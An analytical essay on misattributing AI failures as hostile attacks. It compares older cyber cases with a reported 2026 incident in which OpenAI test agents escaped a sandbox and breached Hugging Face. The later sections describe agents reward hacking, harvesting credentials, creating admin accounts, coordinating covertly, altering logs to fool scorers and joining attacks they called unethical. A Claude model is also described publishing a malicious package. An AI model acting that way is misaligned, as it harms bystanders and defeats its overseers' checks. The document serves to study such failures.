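# Why AI system failures are especially prone to being misread as hostile intent

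## How investigators decide who is behind a harmful computer event

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm that nobody ordered, investigators may mistake the event for an attack, and may then blame a foreign state. One argument holds that AI failures are more likely to be misread this way than other technical failures, for four reasons: even people with full access to an AI model often cannot explain what it did; AI agents, which are models connected to tools so they can pursue a goal without step-by-step direction, act with visible purpose; companies assemble AI systems from parts made in several countries; and the origin of a model is hard to trace.

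In security, attribution means identifying the machine, the operator and any sponsor behind a harmful event. Misattribution means assigning the event to the wrong cause or actor. An investigation that ends without an answer is not misattribution, because nobody has accused the wrong party.

The practice is a good deal older than AI agents. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the common view that a case is either solved or unsolvable. They treat attribution as the gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels: a technical one (how did it happen?), an operational one (what sort of operation was it?) and a strategic one (who was responsible, and why?). Their process usually starts from signs of a break-in. An AI failure may involve no break-in at all, so it helps to divide the work more finely, into five questions:

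1. Was the event a fault or an intervention? Did the system fail by itself, or did some person or program interfere with it?
2. Which software and which machines acted?
3. Who operated them?
4. Did the operator order the harm, or at least foresee it?
5. Did a state stand behind the operator?

Investigators do not have to answer these questions in this order. An intelligence service, for example, sometimes hears of an operation before any alarm goes off on the victim's network. But each question needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the next.

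### What counts as evidence

To tell a fault from an intervention, investigators examine the damaged equipment and logs, the records that computers automatically keep of logins, commands and connections. They look for signs of intrusion, called indicators of compromise. An indicator may be a single fact, such as an internet (IP) address known from earlier break-ins. It may be a hash, a short signature computed from a file, which lets an analyst match a program on the victim's machine with known malicious software (malware). Or it may be a pattern of conduct, such as deceptive emails to junior staff followed by unauthorised remote logins. Even when investigators find that a person caused the damage, that person may not have been hostile. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists insiders among the standard types of threat and points out that some of them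 mean well but make damaging errors.

Identifying the software and machines is mostly forensic work. Analysts reconstruct how the intruder got in, which commands ran, and which outside servers sent instructions. Attackers reuse code and servers to save effort, so a match with an earlier case can link the two. The match is stronger evidence when the shared item is rare, and a hacking tool that everyone uses is no evidence of a link. Researchers tied the Duqu malware to the makers of Stuxnet, which had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, because the two programs shared modules that were not widely available. If the attacker rented a server, the provider will have registration records, but a hijacked server leads back to an owner who may never have noticed the intrusion.

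To link machines to people, investigators rely on the operators' habits and mistakes. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's control infrastructure was active during Shanghai business hours and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. A spying program known as Careto contained Spanish slang. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online nickname "cpyy" to a named man, then used the man's own photo album to place him at a military headquarters in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan, who collect these examples, warn that working hours and language are easy to fake. They find that the most convincing published evidence generally came from an operator's mistake or failure to consider what forensic traces a method would leave.

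### Why intent and sponsorship are hard to prove

The answers become less certain from the third question onwards. Investigators can often establish from files how an intruder entered, but they have to build and test a hypothesis about the motive. Rid and Buchanan write that the code that exploits a flaw "rarely reveals motivation". Attackers may also do less damage than they planned, or break something by accident while exploring an unfamiliar network. A minor power cut could be a deliberate warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during exploration.

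The NotPetya malware of June 2017 raised the fourth question on a large scale. In a 2020 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, spread it through Ukrainian accounting software to disable Ukrainian organisations. The malware also locked the computers of two hospitals in Pennsylvania, which it reached through their connection to another infected organisation. Knowing who released NotPetya does not establish whether they wanted to hit American hospitals. But the prosecutors also allege that the officers designed it to spread between connected networks, which is relevant to what they could have foreseen.

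The software occasionally helps investigators narrow down who is responsible. Stuxnet contained detailed parameters of one model of Iranian centrifuge, and its makers would have needed such centrifuges to test it on. This is strong evidence that they chose the target deliberately, and few governments, let alone private groups, could have built Stuxnet. Most malware is far less specific.

Sponsorship is even harder to establish, because the evidence for it usually lies outside the victim's network, in orders and conversations between people. Intelligence officers use the term "aperture" for the range of sources they can draw on in a case. The Moonlight Maze intrusions into US government and university computers, discovered in 1998, at first overwhelmed the FBI. A Defense Department unit then added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings,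 which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. With this evidence, which few private companies could have gathered, investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker is working for a state. Lohn notes that some governments shelter criminal hackers and may direct or influence them, and that criminal groups sometimes include state hackers working on the side. When evidence is lacking, investigators can fall back on prior suspicion. In a hypothetical case from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi investigators trace an attack to Shia activists in their own country and assume, without adequate evidence, that Iran ordered it. In a crisis, political decisions may also come before the analysis is finished.

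### The Illinois water pump, 2011

Late in 2011, a water pump failed at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checking the control system's logs noticed a login from a Russian IP address under a contractor's name. The district reported it, and on 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center issued a note alleging that an intruder using a Russian address had made the control system switch on and off until the pump burned out. The note leaked, and news reports called the event possibly the first successful cyberattack on US infrastructure.

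The official correction took thirteen days. ICS-CERT, the US Department of Homeland Security's emergency team for industrial control systems, learned of the note on 16 November, obtained a log file and found nothing in it to support a break-in. ICS-CERT and the FBI sent people to the plant to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect records. On 23 November, ICS-CERT announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it had found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials, and that there had been no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia or any other foreign source. It was still analysing why the pump had failed.

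The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, explained the login to the Associated Press (2011). His company had helped set up the control system. In June, while he was on holiday in Russia, someone from the water district called his mobile phone and asked him to look at some data. He logged in, gave his advice and did not mention where he was. The pump broke five months later. Mimlitz said a phone call to him would have cleared the matter up at once.

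The log entry was genuine, and it settled the second question by showing that a machine in Russia had connected under that account. The Illinois centre's error was to treat it as evidence enough on the first question, whether anyone had attacked the plant at all. A login from Russia fits a contractor on holiday about as well as it fits a thief with a stolen password, so its likelihood ratio (how much more probable a clue is under one explanation than under another) was modest until somebody asked the contractor. The five months between login and failure should have weakened the connection further. The note placed the supposed intruder in Russia but did not accuse the Russian government.

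### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

Nobody was trying to deceive the investigators in Illinois, but the Olympic Destroyer malware carried an elaborate false flag, which is evidence that an attacker plants to make an attack look like someone else's work.

The Olympic Destroyer malware struck on 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Display monitors and Wi-Fi failed and the Games' website went down, according to press accounts cited in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, an article on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. The attack was easy to recognize as deliberate, because the malware contained a component for wiping files and deleting backups. It was harder to identify the operator. Analysts soon found resemblances to the code of several known groups, including Chinese groups and Lazarus, which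 security researchers link to North Korea. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) named no culprit and suggested that such a mixture of resemblances might itself be a false flag.

The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's standard programming tools write a hidden record, called the Rich header, into most of the Windows programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each one contributed. Kaspersky's researchers later reported on Securelist that the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. Taken at face value, the match meant that the same people had built both programs on the same set-up.

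The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header described a program made with Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolset. But the file referred to a system library that did not yet exist when Visual Studio 6 was current, and its start-up code had a form that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into the wiper. A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. According to its timestamp, it was created less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and its header appeared to be authentic. The researchers supposed that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgot to forge it. Kaspersky's team had spotted the match with Lazarus on 13 February but held back from naming the group because the match seemed "too good to be true".

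Showing that the evidence had been forged did not reveal who forged it. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still treated attribution as an open question, but noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company previously associated with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. The British authorities did not publicly name a culprit until 19 October 2020, some 32 months after the attack. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributes the attack to Unit 74455 of the GRU, with a stated probability of 95 per cent or more, and reports that the unit tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Sofacy is not among the nine aliases it lists for the unit, so Kaspersky's early evidence may have pointed to the right country but the wrong group.

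On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against six officers of the unit and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The indictment describes individual acts, such as an email that one officer allegedly drafted on 28 November 2017 in the name of an Olympic official. Little of this could have come from the wiped computers in South Korea. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, the British intelligence services and the authorities of several other countries, which suggests how wide a range of sources investigators needed to answer the fifth question.

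Even then, the dates don't fully fit the stated motive. The U.S. Department of Justice presents the campaign as a response to the decision of 5 December 2017 to bar Russian athletes from competing under their flag, but it dates the first preparations to early November. The charges are also accusations, not court findings, and Moscow denied them, the newspaper Dawn reported. The planted evidence caused doubt and extra work at Kaspersky and Recorded Future, but neither company accused North Korea.

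### Models, agents and sandboxes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training on vast amounts of text adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good.

An AI agent is such a model connected to tools and left to run. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model makes a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program that executes code, uses it, evaluates the result and decides on the next step. It may also store notes in a memory. An agent can take dozens of actions this way with no human input between them.

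A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach. Developers test agents in sandboxes so that a mistake damages only things they can do without. A flaw in the sandbox or a connection left open can still give an agent access to outside systems.

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that attribution methods were developed for human adversaries with recognisable habits, and that agents make these methods harder to apply. One person can run thousands of agents, often with nothing visible to distinguish them from human users. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the existing methods can still work, though with more difficulty and more false signals. For example, software can run through lunch breaks and weekends, so investigators can learn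 little from its hours of activity about where its operator lives.

A more serious difficulty arises between the third question and the fourth. People who carry out a break-in by typing the commands themselves generally know what they are doing, so identifying them goes a long way towards establishing intent. The design of purpose-built malware is also evidence of intent. British analysts inferred that the Olympic attack was sabotage because the program was designed to wipe data and disable computers. But an AI agent's operator may supply only a goal and leave the steps to the agent, which may then commit an unintended intrusion by breaking into a target that nobody told it to attack. In that case, investigators may correctly identify the machines and the operator and still find no order to attack. This possibility is relevant to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts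 AI models.

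## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the search for its source

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that serve its website's users. The company soon worked out that the intruder was an automated agent system, but it did not know whose. On 20 July it compared findings with OpenAI, and the two companies realised that the agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability.

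Most of the public record comes from these two companies. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face published a much longer reconstruction, *Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion: technical timeline*, on 27 July. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August.

### The intrusion, 11 to 13 July

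The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form, and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the prototype. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. The next day they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, and later used it as a base for the intrusion. Both companies believe that the agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

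Confidential data first left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Over the next two days the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

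When Hugging Face noticed the intrusion is less clear. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected it "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the discovery on the weekend before.

The event is usually said to have involved about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's explanation of this figure. Hugging Face's analysts recovered that many actions from the period between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the end of the intrusion, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The period begins two days before anything happened on Hugging Face's own systems. By noze's daily counts, 4,914 of the actions, more than a quarter, date from 9 and 10 July, when the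 agents were still building their base and looking around. Hugging Face could count these because, while fighting off the intruder, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's application. The true total is probably higher, since it did not retrieve all of the logs.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the incident with the evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), citing the same review, reports that around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They belonged to many separate test runs, but without OpenAI's records their work looked like one operation. The passages that Schneier quotes from the July timeline describe "the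 agent", in the singular, carrying out a campaign in two stages.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

By the time Hugging Face went public, it had settled the first of the five questions an investigation has to answer. Somebody or something had uploaded a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and moved between internal systems, and no ordinary fault looks like that. The company had also partly answered the second question. It described an "autonomous agent framework" that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The framework appeared to be built on a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) for security research, but Hugging Face did not know which language model was inside it.

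Hugging Face did not name an operator or guess who was behind the agents in its notice. It had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

The usual ways of finding an operator helped little. These agents never set up their own server, noze reports, so there were no rental records to follow. They passed commands and stolen data through public services, such as text-sharing sites, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. Much of this traffic was encrypted, and a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the credentials that analysts found after reproducing the key.

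The accounts the agents used belonged to bystanders. OpenAI later found that the agents had picked up 14 working Hugging Face access tokens from a public dataset. They had also used login details leaked online to take over an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The Modal application belonged to another customer. An investigator who assumed that an account's owner was the one using it could have accused any of these people based on log entries that were all genuine, as the record of the Russian login in Illinois was.

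### The first hypotheses

Hugging Face said the unknown model could have been "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Jailbreaking it means getting around the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a user can remove its safeguards. The difference matters to investigators because the provider of a hosted model may have the customer's account details and records of their requests. If the intruder ran a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider would have those records.

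Both guesses were wrong, though parts of the reasoning behind them were right. The harness did come from a kind of security research, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face was also right that no usage policy was restricting the agents. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters it uses in its products, so nobody had needed to jailbreak them. No outsider could have rented or downloaded the prototype.

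Both hypotheses assumed that the attacker had obtained somebody else's model, and neither included the possibility of a developer testing its own. In a television interview on 2 August, quoted by Tuquero, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that people who talk about cyberattacks think of nation states and hacker groups, and "we don't think about a company like OpenAI". He was speaking after the fact and about people in general, so his remark is weak evidence of what his investigators suspected in July, but it accurately describes the gap in the published hypotheses.

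In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". The word "decoy" also implies an intent to mislead, which the evidence could not support. OpenAI has since reported that the agents made a variety of unsuccessful attempts at exploitation, and some of the supposed decoys may simply have been those failed attempts.

The data the agents took was a better clue. According to the July timeline, as quoted by Schneier, the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The first notice mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets". An agent taking the ExploitGym test would have much more use for the answers than an extortionist would. But the clue would not have ruled out a hostile state, since professional hackers could also use worked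 solutions to hacking problems. It made an agent that had escaped from a test a more likely source, but would not have shown who was running the test.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the breach had affected any of its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, dates the inquiry to 16 July. The date here follows OpenAI's written report.) The two companies were then in contact for about three days before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion.

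OpenAI knew that agents had been misbehaving on its own network. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server failed under the load, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

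These warnings bear on the fourth question, whether the operator ordered the harm or at least foresaw it. OpenAI's account contains no order to attack Hugging Face. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the company should have foreseen an escape, given what its responders had seen in June and early July. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Tuquero reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company for information.

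At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests concerning identities and access rights on the Artifactory server. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down at 17:37. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face, and the agents' activity that set off the alert, which was directed at OpenAI's own infrastructure, had played no part in the break-in there. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion because it was investigating this separate activity. If the agents had not triggered the alert, the search might have gone on for much longer.

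### How the two investigations met

While tracing the internal incident, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been storing files in the account at Organization 1. The files they preserved from it on 20 July included credentials for Hugging Face, so they contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had found that an intruder had taken them. It added that the investigation had also turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

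Together, the three matches made coincidence unlikely, but they are not equally strong. OpenAI says only that the shared credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is sensible because several thieves can hold copies of one stolen credential, and these agents had found some of theirs in public places. The credentials alone were therefore weaker evidence than an exact match might suggest. Two unrelated intruders are much less likely to have used the same account at an outside company for storage. The hostname is the rarest of the three, since few outsiders would have had any reason to come across the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network.

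Neither company could have reached this conclusion from its own evidence. Hugging Face had a hostname in its records, though OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face's analysts first noticed it or whether they knew whose it was. Even if they had recognised it, they could not have determined OpenAI's role from the name alone. OpenAI might have been another victim of the same intruder, or somebody might have broken into OpenAI and launched the attack from there, as attackers routinely do to hide an operation's origin. OpenAI knew that its agents had misused its network, and it had a file of somebody else's credentials, but it could not tell whether anyone had used those credentials to do damage.

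After the match, OpenAI's internal records were the most important evidence. Only OpenAI could connect the actions to particular test runs and models, and so show that its own agents had carried them out, rather than an intruder using its machines. Records linking each agent's outside connections to the run that made them would have shortened the search considerably.

OpenAI's public announcement followed on 21 July and ended with a friendly quotation from Delangue. The same day, Delangue said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was not yet clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

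The search had taken seven days from the end of the intrusion, compared with thirteen days for the correction in Illinois and 32 months for Britain's attribution of Olympic Destroyer. But this comparison makes the methods used in July 2026 look more effective than they were, because the operator noticed that something was wrong, asked the victim for help and told the public a day later. A government that had ordered the attack would have done none of this, and a company that feared prosecution might also have kept quiet.

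Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for its review, which focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. The review gives some independent confirmation of the agents' conduct, but the evidence for the sequence of events from 17 to 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the two companies first discussed the hack around 20 July, which is consistent with OpenAI's account if the customer inquiry is not counted.

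In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI's August report also describes agents using exposed Hugging Face tokens on 26 May, but the company says this happened in an unrelated research task and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July intrusion. Without OpenAI's records, investigators who found the May and July traces might well have taken them for a single operation, prepared patiently over two months. They would then have had reason to suspect a well-resourced adversary, and they would have been wrong if OpenAI's account is right.

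### Did the FBI alert OpenAI?

Accounts differ on what prompted OpenAI to investigate. Paganini (2026) wrote in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, on the website Security Affairs, that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement". A reader could easily take this to mean that the FBI had tipped the company off.

His source was a Reuters investigation. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* gives a fuller version of it, which makes more limited claims than he did. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face reported the hack to the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. Two others said that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Reuters could not establish what had prompted OpenAI to review its logs, or whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation. The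 FBI declined to comment. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them.

OpenAI says it discovered its part in the hack through the monitoring alert of 19 July, and its account of the first response mentions no tip from the FBI. The versions agree that the FBI had heard of the hack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Paganini comes close to saying that the first led to the second, but neither Reuters nor OpenAI gives any evidence for this. A tip is still possible. It would change the lesson of the case, because it would mean that investigators had traced the hack to OpenAI, using Hugging Face's evidence or their own intelligence, before the two companies compared any information.

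### Did anyone blame a state?

No official or independent expert appears to have publicly blamed a state or criminal group before 21 July. Hugging Face named no culprit. The technology news site The Stack, which covered the disclosure before OpenAI came forward, referred only to "attackers". Its report mentioned a Chinese model only because Hugging Face's analysts had used one to read the logs. What the FBI or other agencies suspected in private is unknown.

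The source of the Hugging Face intrusion stayed unknown for a few days, but no foreign government was wrongly accused, so the case does not prove that AI failures lead to such accusations. It better supports the narrower claim that even a capable victim can mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face had thousands of log entries and its own AI tools to read them, yet it described the failure as the work of an "attacker" and looked for someone who had turned a model to hostile use. It correctly concluded that agents had broken in but wrongly assumed that somebody had meant them to.

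Schneier says the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company instead of OpenAI. He offers no evidence for this. Investigators in his scenario have correctly identified the operator, but they would still have to determine whether anyone ordered the attack and whether Beijing was behind it. OpenAI could check its own records to see whether anyone had ordered it, and Hugging Face, which had OpenAI as a customer and was already working with it, was inclined to believe the answer. A Chinese developer could truthfully give the same explanation, but the supporting records would be in China, and American investigators would probably be unable to check them.

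## Why an agent pursuing an ordinary task can look like a deliberate attacker

The July intrusion looked like a professional attack to the people who investigated it. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier, describes a "standard escalation shape" of scouting, remote control and then a spread into the internal network. OpenAI also compares its agents' conduct to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors". Yet OpenAI had only given the agents exercises to solve. The resemblance is less surprising because the exercises involved hacking, but some of the same habits had appeared two months earlier on tasks unrelated to hacking.

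### From a blocked task to a break-in

On 8 May an agent in training was filling in a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, so it could not complete the task honestly. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the Artifactory package server. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note on the same server asking for a copy. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

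The way OpenAI trained its models helps explain why they did not give up. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The score usually depends on the result, not on how the model reached it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its score in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the library, and was rewarded for it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. It gained administrator control of its machine and used that to change the time, which also earned a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the July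 prototype, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be highly persistent, which is useful when a problem has a solution. But 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research agree in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

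Security catalogues such as MITRE's ATT&CK sort hackers' techniques by what each one achieves. An agent with a blocked task has task-related reasons to take many of the same actions. It collects credentials because a password or token gives it access to things it cannot otherwise reach. It moves between machines because the first one it enters rarely has what it needs. Its workspace is temporary and may reset without warning, so lasting access elsewhere is valuable. OpenAI's responders, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents also stage data, storing copies somewhere convenient until they or other agents can fetch them, because a sandbox has few ways of receiving a large file.

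Coordination came about in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on a job derived from them. This coordinator, like the others, had an impossible task, but its budget was unusually large. Some agents persuaded others to run experiments that would probably ruin the persuaded agents' own tasks but would inform the rest. An analyst who intercepted this traffic could easily have mistaken it for a headquarters directing its staff.

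Some agents even engaged in concealment, which investigators normally take as a sign of guilt. In the transcripts the reviewers studied, at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. In their written reasoning, these agents always meant to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned deceiving people.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. An outside investigator looking for a sensible motive would have been unlikely to guess this one.

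Agents run by Anthropic, another AI developer, met a similar chain of obstacles. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The company had told the models, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes one incident in which Claude was trying to publish a software package. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude tried to obtain money for a phone number, failed, and found an email provider that did not ask for one. The malicious package it then published ran on fifteen real systems. Claude had noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, but then concluded that the environment was staged.

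### Purpose without a hostile sponsor

Calling the conduct in such an event purposeful means only that it was organised around a result and adapted to obstacles. It is easy to confuse this with the separate claim that a person or a state had that purpose.

There is strong evidence that the July intrusion was purposeful, so it would be misleading to call it a random malfunction. The agents switched methods when one failed and built on one another's discoveries. The board's main coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once the agents it sent to investigate found no link between the company's systems and the programs they had to attack in ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joined in.

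But none of this is evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. The company wanted to measure its models' abilities, and cheating would have spoiled the measurement. IST, a security think tank, examined the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents along with one at a British government institute. It judged that the agents were intent on completing their task, or on seeming to complete it, and had no broader goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the July agents were not "trying to break things".

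Failures in older technology, such as a worn-out pump, seldom looked purposeful. When investigators saw signs of purpose, such as the collection of passwords, they could usually infer that a person was responsible, and often a hostile one.

Software could be mistaken for a deliberate attack even before AI agents. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that was supposed to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread too fast, and it disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. The program also erased its tracks. "We are currently under attack," a Berkeley scientist warned other administrators that night, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). A Cornell commission later concluded that Morris had been reckless but had probably not intended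 the chaos.

The Morris worm shows that people could mistake an experiment for an attack long before AI agents existed. But Morris wrote every step his program took, while the staff who started the ExploitGym runs let their agents choose the steps.

### What visible purpose is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives a way to work out how much an investigator's conclusion should change. Here "attack" means that somebody ordered the harm, and "accident" means that nobody did, whether a pump wore out or an agent broke in unasked. The rule is:

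odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that among the harmful events reaching an investigator there is one attack for every nine accidents, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The evidence is a multi-step intrusion, with stolen credentials and movement between machines. Half of all attacks look like that (probability 0.5), but only one accident in a thousand does (0.001). The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and the calculation goes:

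1/9 × 500 ≈ 56 to 1, or a probability of attack of about 98 per cent

Now suppose that agents have become common and that one accident in ten looks like a multi-step intrusion. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.1 = 5:

1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56 to 1, or a probability of attack of about 36 per cent

The clue and the attackers' behaviour are the same in both calculations. Only the range of things that accidents can look like has changed. An investigator who keeps using the old figure will feel 98 per cent sure of accusations that are wrong nearly two times out of three. The probability that a state ordered the event is at most 36 per cent, because that is the probability that anyone did.

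The result depends heavily on the share of accidents that look like intrusions, and one in ten may well be too high. If the share is one in a hundred, the probability of attack is still about 85 per cent, and it drops below one half only when the share exceeds about 5.6 per cent. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the true share. Anthropic found that a model had broken into a real organisation in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that is a share of all test runs, nearly all of which harmed nobody, whereas an investigator needs the share of harmful accidents that look like intrusions.

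There is reason to expect it to be lower outside laboratories. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the ExploitGym test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The prior odds of an attack may also change, because attackers can use agents. If attacks became common enough to raise those odds to 1 to 3, the 36 per cent would go back up to about 63 per cent. The example therefore suggests that visible purpose is weaker evidence of an attacker than it was, but nobody can yet say how much weaker.

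### Message boards on public wikis

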